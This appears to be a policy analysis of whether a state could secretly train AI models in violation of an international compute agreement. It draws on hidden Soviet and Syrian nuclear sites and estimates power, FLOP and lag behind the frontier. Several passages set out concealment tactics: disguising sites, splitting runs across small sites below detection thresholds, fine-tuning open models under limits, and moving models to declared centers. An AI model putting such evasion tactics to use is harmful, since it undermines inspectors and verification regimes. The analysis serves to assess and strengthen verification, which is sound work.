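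Baker and colleagues based the ranking on existing research, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis, so it does not show that human sources have a better record of finding data centers. They rate the effectiveness of all three human methods as unclear. A state could limit the secret to a small, carefully vetted group. Wasil and colleagues add that it could stop employees from contacting inspectors, and they suggest regular in-person interviews to counter this. But inspectors can interview only the people they know about, and a state could leave a hidden site's staff off its list.

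Satellites can also revisit every site in a country, an advantage the ranking does not capture. A suspicious image is more useful if an agency can find someone who worked at the site. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect whistleblower programs to complement physical searches for hidden sites.

Baker and colleagues expect that as AI systems take over more of the work of developing AI, fewer people would be able to report a violation, though some humans would probably remain as managers and as data center builders and technicians. A future hidden site might therefore need far fewer researchers than GPT-4 did, but still need nearly as many people to build it.

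## What do hidden nuclear plants and other concealed industrial sites show?

The United States eventually located every Soviet plant that made uranium or plutonium for bombs, including some that released more heat than any data center does today. Finding a plant sometimes took more than a decade, and at times American analysts knew where a plant was without knowing what it did. The purpose of one site stayed secret for at least twelve years, although its location was known. That site drew up to 100 MW, close to the published estimates of the most a state could hide.

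Enrichment plants, which turn natural uranium into bomb material, are the closest match to a data center because older ones drew a large, steady supply of electricity and turned it into heat. Reactors produce their own heat, so they show whether a state can hide heat but provide little evidence about whether it can hide a power supply.

| Site | Power | How long outsiders did not know | What gave it away |
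|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk-26, plutonium reactors | Three reactors, up to 1,800 MW of heat each | About 7 years until the earliest published report, and at least 11 until analysts confirmed its purpose | Someone who had been there |
| Verkh Neyvinsk, older enrichment plant | About 910 MW of electricity in 1959 | At most 12 years | Power lines, Soviet publications and aerial photographs |
| Nizhnyaya Tura, nuclear weapons site | Up to 100 MW of electricity | Purpose unknown for at least 12 years | A closed area with its own power supply |
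| Verkh Neyvinsk, newer enrichment plant | About 6 MW at its 1999 capacity (calculated below) | At least 12 years | Nothing had by 1969 |
| Al Kibar, Syrian reactor | None, because Israel bombed it before it ran | International inspectors heard of it about nine months after the bombing | Equipment purchases, cooling pipes and uranium particles |

### Reactors inside a mountain

Krasnoyarsk-26 was a closed city on the Yenisei River in Siberia. Bukharin, Cochran and Norris (1999) report in *Nuclear Weapons Databook* that it had three reactors 200 to 250 meters underground. Each initially produced about 1,600 MW of heat and eventually reached 1,800 MW. The first started in August 1958, and the others followed in 1961 and 1964. At full power, the three released as much heat as 54 data centers of 100 MW each.

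Nuclear Engineering International reports that the builders laid more than a million cubic meters of concrete. The computer rooms for a 1 GW data center would require removing about 1.2 million cubic meters of rock, so a state has already done underground work on roughly that scale.

The builders also installed fans that could move about a million cubic meters of air an hour, or 278 cubic meters a second. If that air warmed by 10 °C, it would carry away:

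278 m³/s × 1.2 kg/m³ × 1,005 J/kg°C × 10 °C = about 3.4 MW

Air could therefore have removed less than a thousandth of the heat, and water had to remove the rest. Two of the reactors used water once and discharged it into the Yenisei, together releasing up to 3,600 MW of heat. If the river carries about 3,000 cubic meters a second, that would warm it by 0.3 °C once the water had mixed, although the water near the outlet would be much hotter. An underground data center of 100 MW would release one thirty-sixth as much heat. A large river can absorb that, but few places have both a mountain and a river of that size.

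The plant also released radioactive contamination into the Yenisei, which investigators traced for more than 800 km downstream in 1990. A data center would produce no such contamination, and its warm water would leave no lasting trace.

Construction began in 1950. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr 2018) includes a report from a CIA source, possibly a returned German prisoner of war, who was at the plant in mid-1957. The source described installations that were "entirely underground", eight watchtowers, and intense heat rising from an elevator shaft. The guards were forbidden to speculate about what the plant did, but some people there were convinced it was a nuclear site. They were right, but the heat cannot have come from the reactors, because none was running yet.

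The report did not settle the matter. NonPro Archive's *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes an American estimate with figures up to mid-1961, when Krasnoyarsk-26's first reactor had been running for almost three years. Analysts had identified two major plutonium sites, near Kyshtym and Tomsk, and thought there might be others but lacked the evidence to confirm them. According to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, they had also identified Krasnoyarsk-26 by 1965. The United States therefore confirmed the plant's purpose 11 to 15 years after construction began. Other agencies may have had better information that remains secret.

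Some signs of the buried plant were still visible from the air. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970), an American analysis of aerial images, identified electricity lines, steam pipes and a railroad tunnel leading to the underground area. It also described a group of nearby factory buildings whose purpose the analysts could not determine. They found no clues in the rail cars or the equipment in the yards.

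### Working out a plant's power from a magazine photograph

Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* explains how the CIA estimated the electricity supply of the Verkh Neyvinsk enrichment plant in the Ural Mountains. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once controlled Boston's power network, noticed a Soviet magazine photograph of the control room for the Urals electricity grid. A diagram on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them, but censors had taped over the names and meters.

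Reeves recognized one panel as a hydroelectric station near Perm because a Soviet trade journal had shown how its transmission lines connected. He could then follow the lines to other stations. He guessed that dots on the panels represented generators, and the number of dots matched the number of generators a British delegation had counted on a visit in 1957.

The magazine had cropped the lines running north from Verkh Neyvinsk out of the photograph. A Soviet book celebrating forty years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of one line "to Sverdlovsk", the region's main city, as 102 miles. Reeves measured 102 miles along the railroad from the line's starting point and reached Verkh Neyvinsk instead. Photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region confirmed other parts of the route.

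In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the plant was supplied with 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. In July an American U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts found that his estimate was about 10% too high, which puts the true figure near 910 MW. Reeves had worked from a censored photograph, yet he came closer than Epoch AI expects to get with modern satellite images. But his method was precisely checked only this once, and he needed eight months, more than a hundred Soviet publications, and reports from former prisoners of war.

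He also knew which sites to study. The CIA had already identified Verkh Neyvinsk as an enrichment plant, so Reeves only had to measure it. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* (1961) describes the harder task of finding an unknown site. Analysts searched satellite photographs south of Sverdlovsk for new industry that could explain the large amount of power in the area, and found none in the cloud-free areas. They could infer from the surplus electricity on the grid that such industry might exist, but not where it was.

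In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalled that photographs took longer to interpret than he had expected. Soviet engineers had not copied American plants, so experts could need months to understand what a picture showed. An AI data center with an unfamiliar cooling system could cause a similar delay.

### A 100 MW site with an unknown purpose

Reeves also estimated that a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura, in the northern Urals, was using up to 100 MW. That is the closest in size to the hidden data centers in the published estimates. The Soviet Union founded the site in 1947 to enrich uranium and later used it to assemble nuclear weapons. Bukharin writes that Washington knew the site existed by 1959 but only later learned what it was for.

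This supports the view that a state can more easily disguise the purpose of a 100 MW site than hide the site itself. The power supply drew analysts' attention, but they could not tell from it what the electricity was for. The Soviet Union did not allow inspectors to visit such sites, so it could keep a site's purpose secret even after analysts found the location. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might be able to demand a visit. If they could, and the state complied, a site would have to avoid suspicion altogether, which is harder.

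A state can also convert an existing building, as the Soviet Union did for its first enrichment plant at Verkh Neyvinsk, which went into a nearly finished aircraft factory with 50,000 square meters of floor space. Soviet planners chose the site partly because it already had this building, a railroad, power lines and two artificial lakes for cooling. The plant's enrichment machines used about 50 MW, and the first ones started in mid-1948, less than two and a half years after work began. The computers in a data center of that power would need only about a fifth of the factory's floor space.

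### How the Soviet Union kept its secrets

Soviet planners chose the site of their first plutonium complex partly to avoid visible steam. They originally wanted to build near the Ufa River and use cooling towers. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the atomic project, warned that steam from the towers would reveal the plant, especially in winter. He proposed a lake site instead, where enough cold water would make towers unnecessary. Others objected that pilots could navigate by the lake. Kurchatov replied that the area had many lakes of similar shape, and the planners accepted his proposal.

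The Soviet government built ten closed cities for its nuclear program. It left them off maps, banned flights over them and censored their residents' mail. Prisoners did much of the construction, and Bukharin reports that more than 27,000 of them were working at Krasnoyarsk-26 in 1953. The authorities sent prisoners who had finished work at the nuclear sites to remote camps and, on release, to distant regions.

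These measures may have made leaks extremely rare. Suppose 27,000 people had a 50% chance of keeping the secret between them, and each acted independently. Each person's chance of revealing it would have to be only about 1 in 39,000:

27,000 ÷ ln 2 = about 39,000

That is far below the 1 in 1,000 used earlier to illustrate the risk from a data center's staff. Prisoners who never learned what they were building also had less to reveal. Some may have talked without any report reaching the West or becoming public. Even so, a large workforce does not guarantee a quick leak if the state can isolate it so completely. Few governments today could isolate an AI company's engineers that way, many of whom have worked or studied abroad.

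German scientists were the main weakness in this system. The Soviet Union needed their expertise but expected them to go home, so it kept them away from weapons work and made them wait about two years before leaving. They still gave the West much of its early information about the program.

Soviet publicity also helped. In September 1958, Soviet delegates at a conference in Geneva announced a new nuclear power station "somewhere in Siberia". According to Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia*, the announcement became the key to understanding how the Soviet Union made plutonium. A company that secretly trained a powerful model might also be tempted to use or announce it, but by then the training run would be over.

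Bukharin concludes that satellites, aircraft and other remote sensors were the best American sources, while a shortage of reliable people on the ground left large gaps. This seems to conflict with Baker and colleagues, who rank human sources above satellites for checking an AI agreement. The difference is partly due to the kind of information each method could provide. Remote sensors located the large plants, but people had the best chance of learning what went on inside, as the 1957 report from Krasnoyarsk-26 shows. Human sources were also the hardest to obtain in a country as closed as the Soviet Union.

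### Syria's reactor

Israel destroyed a building at Al Kibar, in Syria's Deir al-Zor province, in September 2007. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, describes the investigation that followed in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Its director told member states in June 2008 that the agency had received information alleging that the building was an unfinished reactor.

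By the end of October 2007, Syria had cleared and leveled the site, as IAEA (2010) reports. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria refused further visits. It insisted that the building had been an ordinary military one. The evidence that remained was nevertheless strong:

- The site had enough pumping capacity for cooling water to serve a reactor, as IAEA (2010) found.
- Syria had tried to buy pumping equipment and large quantities of graphite, a material that slows neutrons in some reactors.
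- Samples contained processed uranium of a type that Syria had never declared, according to IAEA (2009). Syria blamed the Israeli missiles.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes the agency as saying by 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. More recently, The Jerusalem Post reported that inspectors had found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel made in Syria. They had been unable to get to the fuel for more than fifteen years after the bombing. Uranium is so dense that 73 tonnes occupies less than four cubic meters.

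The reactor never ran, so its heat cannot have exposed it. The case is more useful for understanding how a site might be detected during construction and purchasing, when an AI site would also be vulnerable. But a leveled data center would leave no equivalent of uranium particles, and inspectors who arrived nine months later might find pipes and cables that could have come from any factory.

### When enrichment stopped needing so much power

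A bomb made from uranium needs a high concentration of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Gaseous diffusion, the early industrial method of raising that concentration, uses compressors to force a uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through only a little more easily, so operators must repeat the step thousands of times. Running the compressors takes a huge amount of electricity.

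A gas centrifuge spins the same gas very fast in a cylinder, so the heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones stay closer to the center. This needs far fewer steps and much less compression than gaseous diffusion.

Engineers measure the work of separation in separative work units (SWU). The first plant at Verkh Neyvinsk had a design capacity of 7,500 SWU a year, enough for 100 grams of bomb-grade uranium a day, and its machines used 50 MW. Assuming that a modern centrifuge uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the same output would need:

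7,500 SWU × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 43 kW

That is the average electricity use of about 36 American homes. The comparison overstates the usual saving from centrifuges, since the first Soviet plant was very inefficient. Mature diffusion plants used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU, roughly fifty times as much as centrifuges. Even that saving meant electricity use was no longer a useful clue. A state could now make material for a bomb each year in a plant that used no more power and gave off no more heat than a small office building.

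The Soviet Union opened a pilot centrifuge plant at Verkh Neyvinsk in 1957 and completed a full-scale one there between 1962 and 1964. American analysts judged in July 1964 that significant production by centrifuge was unlikely because the diffusion plants were so large. NonPro Archive's *Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023) summarizes an American estimate from September 1969 that still treated Soviet centrifuge experiments as speculative.

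The new plant's building is 1,100 meters long. By 1999 the plant had a capacity of a million SWU a year, which would take about 6 MW with modern centrifuges and about 270 MW by diffusion. American analysts could see the site and had estimated its power supply well, but they wrongly assumed they knew what the power was used for. From 1973 the Soviet Union also replaced diffusion machines with centrifuges inside an older building, which would have looked much the same from above.

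### Are more efficient AI chips like centrifuges?

If an agreement bans training runs above a fixed amount of compute, better chips would reduce the power needed for a banned run, as centrifuges reduced the power needed to enrich uranium. At the recent pace of improvement, that power falls by nearly a third each year. A run with the same compute and length as Grok 3's would need about 28 MW by early 2030 instead of 150 MW. At that rate, a fiftyfold saving would take about twelve years.

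The comparison with secret enrichment plants fails for a state that wants to match the latest models. The separation work needed for one bomb stays about the same, so every gain in efficiency makes a secret plant smaller. Frontier training compute has been growing much faster than efficiency, so the largest runs need more power every year.

Outsiders also could not easily watch the supply of Soviet centrifuges, because Soviet engineers developed and produced their own with help from German and Austrian scientists. A state without its own chip industry must import AI chips or divert them. China is closer to the Soviet position because Huawei makes AI chips there, although they are less efficient than Nvidia's.

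That difference in efficiency is also much smaller than the one that misled American analysts. An observer who knows a data center's megawatts but not its chips might misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of two or three, or somewhat more with old equipment, whereas mistaking a centrifuge plant for a diffusion plant could lead to misjudging its output by a factor of fifty. Power is therefore a better guide to an AI site's capacity than it was to an enrichment plant's. But it offers little help in detecting the other Soviet method, changing the equipment inside a known building, which the owner of a cryptocurrency mine could also do.

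### What the discovered sites leave out

Any list of hidden sites omits those that nobody has found, so readers cannot tell from the list alone how good the search was. Suppose observers have found ten sites. They have probably missed two or three others if they find 80% of such sites, but about ten if they find only half.

The Soviet nuclear program is an unusually useful case because Russians have since described it openly, so historians can compare what existed with what the United States had found. Bukharin lists nine of the ten closed cities among the sites the United States had correctly identified by 1965, and the CIA had its own name for the tenth. He thinks analysts probably missed some less distinctive sites, such as factories and institutes in Moscow and other large cities that made non-nuclear parts for weapons. A 10 MW data center in an industrial district is more like those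 factories than like a plutonium complex.

Discovery also came slowly compared with the time an AI project would need. As an illustration, suppose that a site like Krasnoyarsk-26 had an even chance of staying hidden for its first seven years, and that the monthly risk was constant. A data center that needed secrecy for 30 months would then escape discovery with probability:

0.5^(30 ÷ 84) = 78%

The earlier illustration, which assumed a 3% monthly risk, gave 40%. The seven years used in this calculation are uncertain because they end at the earliest report the CIA has released, and somebody may have known sooner.

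Modern sensors should shorten the delay considerably. The United States had no satellite photographs until 1960, and its spy planes made few flights over the Soviet Union. A flight over the Urals in July 1959 missed the plutonium complex at Kyshtym because of cloud. Today's satellites pass over every country repeatedly, and some carry radar that works through cloud, so an analyst could probably watch a site like Krasnoyarsk-26 being built.

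Chip imports give today's observers another advantage. Soviet planners used domestic and allied uranium and could keep the whole supply chain within closed borders. The builder of a hidden AI site would usually have to get tens of thousands of chips from a market that other governments watch, much as Syria had to look abroad for graphite and pumps. The number of chips smuggled into China shows that this is possible, but every purchase adds people who could reveal the project.

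Nuclear plants were also easier to identify because they leave radioactive traces and supply weapons whose tests are hard to hide. A nuclear arsenal takes years to produce, whereas a training run may last only a few months. Observers eventually found much larger Soviet plants, but this is weak evidence that they would find a 100 MW data center in time.

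## What could a hidden site train, and how far behind the frontier would it be?

A hidden site drawing 100 MW could perform about 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, roughly the compute that xAI used for Grok 3 and Grok 4. If other developers kept growing at their past pace, the site would be well behind them by 2030. If an agreement stopped them, the site could in less than a year exceed every limit on training compute that researchers have proposed.

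### From megawatts to FLOP

The compute of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run:

chips = facility power ÷ power per H100e

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. Suppose, in round numbers, that each H100e needs 1 kW of facility power and can perform 10^15 operations per second, which is an H100's peak on 16-bit numbers. Suppose also that it sustains 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. A 1 MW site then holds 1,000 chips, and its run comes to:

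1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million = about 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Two of these round numbers are wrong for today's hardware. An H100e needs 1.05 to 1.65 kW of facility power, which lowers the result. But most frontier training probably uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is twice as fast, and that raises the result by more. Today's chips therefore do 1.2 to 1.9 times as much work per megawatt as the round numbers give. The chips Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in 2028 would do almost four times as much.

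| Facility power | FLOP in 90 days, round numbers | With today's chips | With chips expected in 2028 | Known models of about this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 3.1 × 10^24 | 3.7–5.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 10 MW | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.7–5.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| 100 MW | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.7–5.8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | Grok 3, Grok 4 |
| 1,000 MW | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.7–5.8 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | None with a public estimate |

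A published design for a much larger run gives nearly the same answer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that 10 GW would power about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 GPUs, which would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilization. That is 5 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt, or about 6 × 10^24 over 90 days at 40% utilization, just above the top of the range for today's chips.

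Every figure in the table would fall by a quarter if the chips sustained only 30% of their peak speed. The type of chip matters more. At the efficiency of Huawei's site in Horinger, a megawatt supports only about 370 H100e and would yield about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A Chinese project limited to domestic chips would therefore need around 200 MW to match 100 MW of Nvidia chips.

### How far behind a growing frontier?

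If frontier runs draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, a 100 MW site would have between 1/40 and 1/160 of their power. One way to express that gap in years is to ask how long ago the frontier drew 100 MW. If its power grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, the answer is:

ln(40) ÷ ln(2.2) = 4.7 years

ln(160) ÷ ln(2.2) = 6.4 years

The longer lag comes from combining a high forecast with a growth rate too low to reach it. Frontier runs would reach 16 GW by 2030 only if their power grew about 2.9-fold a year, which gives a lag of 4.8 years. Whatever the future growth rate, the frontier passed 100 MW in 2025, so a 100 MW site in early 2030 would be nearly five years behind in power.

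A hidden site would be less far behind in compute, because it could use newer chips than the frontier had in 2025. With the same chips and run length as frontier developers, it would perform 1/40 to 1/160 as many FLOP. Frontier compute has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year, so the site would be 2.6 to 3.5 years behind.

Better algorithms, which cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold every year, shorten the lag again. At that rate, as Scher and Thiergart point out, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Frontier training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, so compute and algorithms together advance the frontier by a factor of 4.2 × 3 = 12.6 a year. If the hidden project knew everything its rivals know about algorithms, through publications or theft, it would be 1.5 to 2 years behind.

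| What the lag measures | Growth at the frontier | Lag in 2030 behind a 4 GW run | Lag in 2030 behind a 16 GW run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2.2 times a year | 4.7 years | 6.4 years |
| Training compute | 4.2 times a year | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| Compute adjusted for better algorithms | 12.6 times a year | 1.5 years | 2.0 years |

The last row comes closest to measuring the lag in what the models can do, but it is the most favorable to the hidden project. If the site had chips from 2027, new chips would do about 2.7 times as much work per watt, assuming a 40% annual improvement, and the lag would grow by about five months. If its researchers had also learned nothing from outside since 2027, the lag would grow by another 16 months. The project would then be about three to four years behind. The estimate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and part of the gain may come from methods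 that work only on clusters larger than the hidden one.

Extending a training run from 100 to 300 days would gain the project less than three months on its rivals. The longer run performs three times as much compute, equal to about nine months of frontier growth, but it finishes more than six months later.

A hidden site would be less far behind the frontier now than in 2030. Today's frontier runs may draw 300 to 900 MW, which puts a 100 MW site about nine months to a year and a half behind in compute. Each further year that the site stays the same size while frontier power grows by a factor of 2.2 adds about half a year to that lag.

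Whether a lag of that length matters depends on what the state could have done openly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A state whose companies are that close to the frontier would gain nothing from a hidden site that is years behind, unless an agreement had stopped their open work.

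### If an agreement stops the frontier

When the frontier stands still, a hidden site falls no further behind, and every month of training brings it closer. Proposed agreements would generally set a limit on the total FLOP of one training run. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled the limits in four of them:

- Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP.
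- Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP.
- Miotti and colleagues (2025), in *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would both set the ban at 10^27 FLOP and require a license above 10^25.

The table uses the round numbers from the calculation above to estimate how soon a hidden site would reach each ban.

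| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Limit on the size of a cluster | Time for a 1 MW site to reach the ban | Time for a 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100e outside monitored sites | 29 days | 7 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | 290 days | 3 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 79 years | 290 days |
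| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 79 years | 290 days |

With today's chips and 8-bit numbers, a 100 MW site would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 150 to 240 days. A 10 MW site would need several years, too long to be a practical threat to the highest limits, but it would pass 10^25 FLOP within a month.

Three of the proposals also limit how many chips can work together, which determines how quickly a cluster that obeys the limit could break the ban on total compute. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' limit, about 10,000 H100s, would take eight years to reach 10^27. Aguirre's limit allows ten times as many chips, so a cluster at that limit could reach 10^27 in 290 days. Inspectors would have to check what that cluster was doing as well as count its chips.

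The lowest limit is far below the compute used to train existing models. With today's algorithms, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model weaker than DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download. A state with a 1 MW site could therefore violate Scher and colleagues' agreement within a month without gaining a dangerous model.

The limit is low because algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold every year, after five years 10^24 FLOP would do what 2.4 × 10^26 does now, close to the scale of Grok 3. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well as training itself. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted runs between 10^22 and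 10^24 FLOP used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of forbidden research.

Those research restrictions matter as much to a hidden site's prospects as its power does. Suppose an agreement froze the frontier at the end of 2026, at the 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP implied by past growth. With today's algorithms and chips, a 100 MW site would need 2.4 to 3.7 years to match it. If the restrictions worked, the project would gain nothing by waiting for better algorithms. But if algorithms improved threefold in the first year, a project that waited for them could complete its run in only 290 to 450 days, finishing about two years after the agreement began.

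If inspectors tracked all newly made chips, the hidden site would also be limited to the equipment it had when the agreement began. If tracking failed, newer chips could let it roughly double its compute every two years at the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that any compute limit has to fall over time because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model requires.

A longer run is also more valuable if the frontier has stopped, because nobody overtakes the project while it trains. Running for 300 days instead of 100 triples the compute but leaves more time for the site to be discovered. At the 3% monthly risk of discovery used earlier as an illustration, the additional 200 days would lower the chance of staying hidden by nearly a fifth.

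### Could a state link several hidden sites?

All these figures assume one site. A state that could hide only 10 or 20 MW in one place might link several such sites and train one model across them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training needs a few large, identifiable data centers "increasingly fragile". It also cites a more extreme view from Mueller, a critic of compute controls, who argues that governing computing in general would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure.

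In ordinary training, all the chips have to synchronize after each step. The simplest way to split that work between sites is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, and then the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and average them. In Epoch AI's design for a 10 GW run, 23 sites of 300 to 800 MW process a batch of data every five seconds and have a quarter of a second to exchange results. That takes 4,800 km of dedicated fiber-optic cable carrying 6 petabits per second, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Companies could afford it, but a state would have to dig trenches between its sites to lay the cable, which could help reveal them.

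Newer methods need far less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains independently for many steps before it shares anything. Sharing every 500 steps cuts the traffic about five-hundredfold, with only a small loss of quality. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight is equivalent to training with 1.5 times less compute. By that estimate, eight sites of 12.5 MW each would match a single site of about 67 MW. At the rate the frontier is growing, the loss adds a little over three months to the lag.

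*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from a team at Google, also removes the requirement in earlier versions that every site wait for the slowest one. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever sites have sent them, merges them once a minimum number have arrived, and sends the result back while training continues. A site that fails drops out and catches up later.

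The Google team simulated clusters in which each chip failed once a year on average. With 2.4 million chips in a single group, the cluster did useful work only 40% of the time. Splitting the chips into 16 groups raised that to 86%. At 150,000 chips, closer to the size of a hidden project, the gain was smaller, from 88% to 99%. The models matched the quality of ordinary training, but the team trained them on thousands of chips and tested larger clusters only in simulation. The results are good evidence that the method works at around 10 MW and weaker evidence that it works at 100 MW.

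Communication between hidden sites might not reveal them. When Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet, trained its INTELLECT-1 model, its sites worked for 38 minutes between exchanges of model changes. If hidden sites did the same with a trillion-parameter model and sent the changes as 8-bit numbers, each would send 8 trillion bits per exchange, or about 3.5 gigabits per second on average. A 10-gigabit business connection could carry that. A steady flow of that size between two sites disguised as warehouses might still interest an intelligence agency that was already watching one of them.

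The largest training runs over the internet so far are a poor guide to what a state could do. Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that they had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. The largest active network it found was sustaining 9 × 10^17 operations per second, about as much as a 2 MW site. The compute used by these projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, and would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends held. Epoch AI thought the technical problems were solvable but doubted that the trends would hold, mainly because the organizers depend on volunteers and small companies for their chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that most of these projects set out to show that such training is possible, not to get the best performance. A government that owned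 its chips and chose its own sites would not depend on volunteers and could train for performance.

Linking sites therefore weakens the case for judging a covert project by its largest site. Scher and Thiergart think a state breaking an agreement could easily afford to split a run across their twenty sites of 5,000 chips, even if that cost 30% more than using one site. They estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW detection threshold.

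Two limits remain. Splitting the run does nothing to reduce the number of chips that the state has to acquire in secret. It also multiplies the places where something can go wrong. If each of ten sites has a 90% chance of staying hidden, and the risks are independent, all ten stay hidden only 35% of the time:

0.9^10 = 0.35

For an 80% chance that none of ten sites is found, each would need about a 98% chance of staying hidden if the risks were independent. They are not, since the sites would share suppliers, staff and methods of disguise, and the discovery of one could lead investigators to the rest. But small sites are much easier to pass off as something else, so each could have a far better chance of staying hidden than one large site would. A state should prefer ten 10 MW sites to one 100 MW site if it is nearly certain it can hide each of them. If it is unsure of hiding any site, it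 should build as few as possible.

### Is the largest run the right measure?

The second objection is that a covert project's success depends on all its computing, not just its one large run. Researchers need chips to test ideas before the final run and to use the model afterward. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing. If a hidden 100 MW site divided its work the same way, only a quarter of the total calculated above would go into the final model. That is about 10^26 FLOP with today's chips, and the smaller run would add about a year to the site's lag behind a growing frontier.

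The frontier companies' lead is also larger in total computing than in any single training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. With roughly 15 million H100e in use worldwide at the end of that year, that averages 1 to 1.5 million each, or 11 to 25 times as much as a 100 MW site could hold. Since then, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, faster than the power used by the largest training runs.

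The AI Futures Project relies on this argument in its *AI 2040* scenario, where about half of the world's AI computing is used for AI research and the covert project advances slowly because it has only 1/200 as much computing. *Additional research for Plan A* calls this modeling a best guess and says that team members had different intuitions about it and that further work could improve it considerably.

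The argument is persuasive as long as other projects continue. It fails under an agreement that stops them, because the covert project would then have no rivals with more chips. Under Scher and colleagues' rules, nobody could gather more than 16 H100e outside a monitored site, and a secret site with 60,000 could run experiments that no one else was allowed to attempt. A stricter agreement would therefore give a cheating state a larger advantage.

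A covert project could also skip most of the large run by downloading one of the many capable models that are free and training it further, which usually needs much less compute than training from scratch. Scher and colleagues would limit such additional training to 10^23 FLOP. A 1 MW site would pass that in three days, and even 16 H100s would take only about six months. Reinforcement learning suits this approach because most of the compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which separate sites can do with little communication. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, more than 800 separate machines produced the attempts, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

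Once a model is trained, the hidden site no longer limits how widely its owner can use it. The owner could copy it to declared data centers and run it among ordinary work, unless inspectors could tell which model the chips were running. Scher and Thiergart consider inference difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy. They see promise in security strong enough to keep a model from leaving a closely inspected data center, but that works only for data centers inspectors know about.

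While other developers are still advancing the frontier, the largest training run a hidden site could complete is a fair measure of how far a covert project would trail them. If anything, it understates the gap, because the project would also be short of chips for experiments. Under an agreed freeze on frontier development, the same measure can be badly misleading. A site too small to train a frontier model from scratch could still improve an existing one past the agreed limit, and a declared data center could then run the result.
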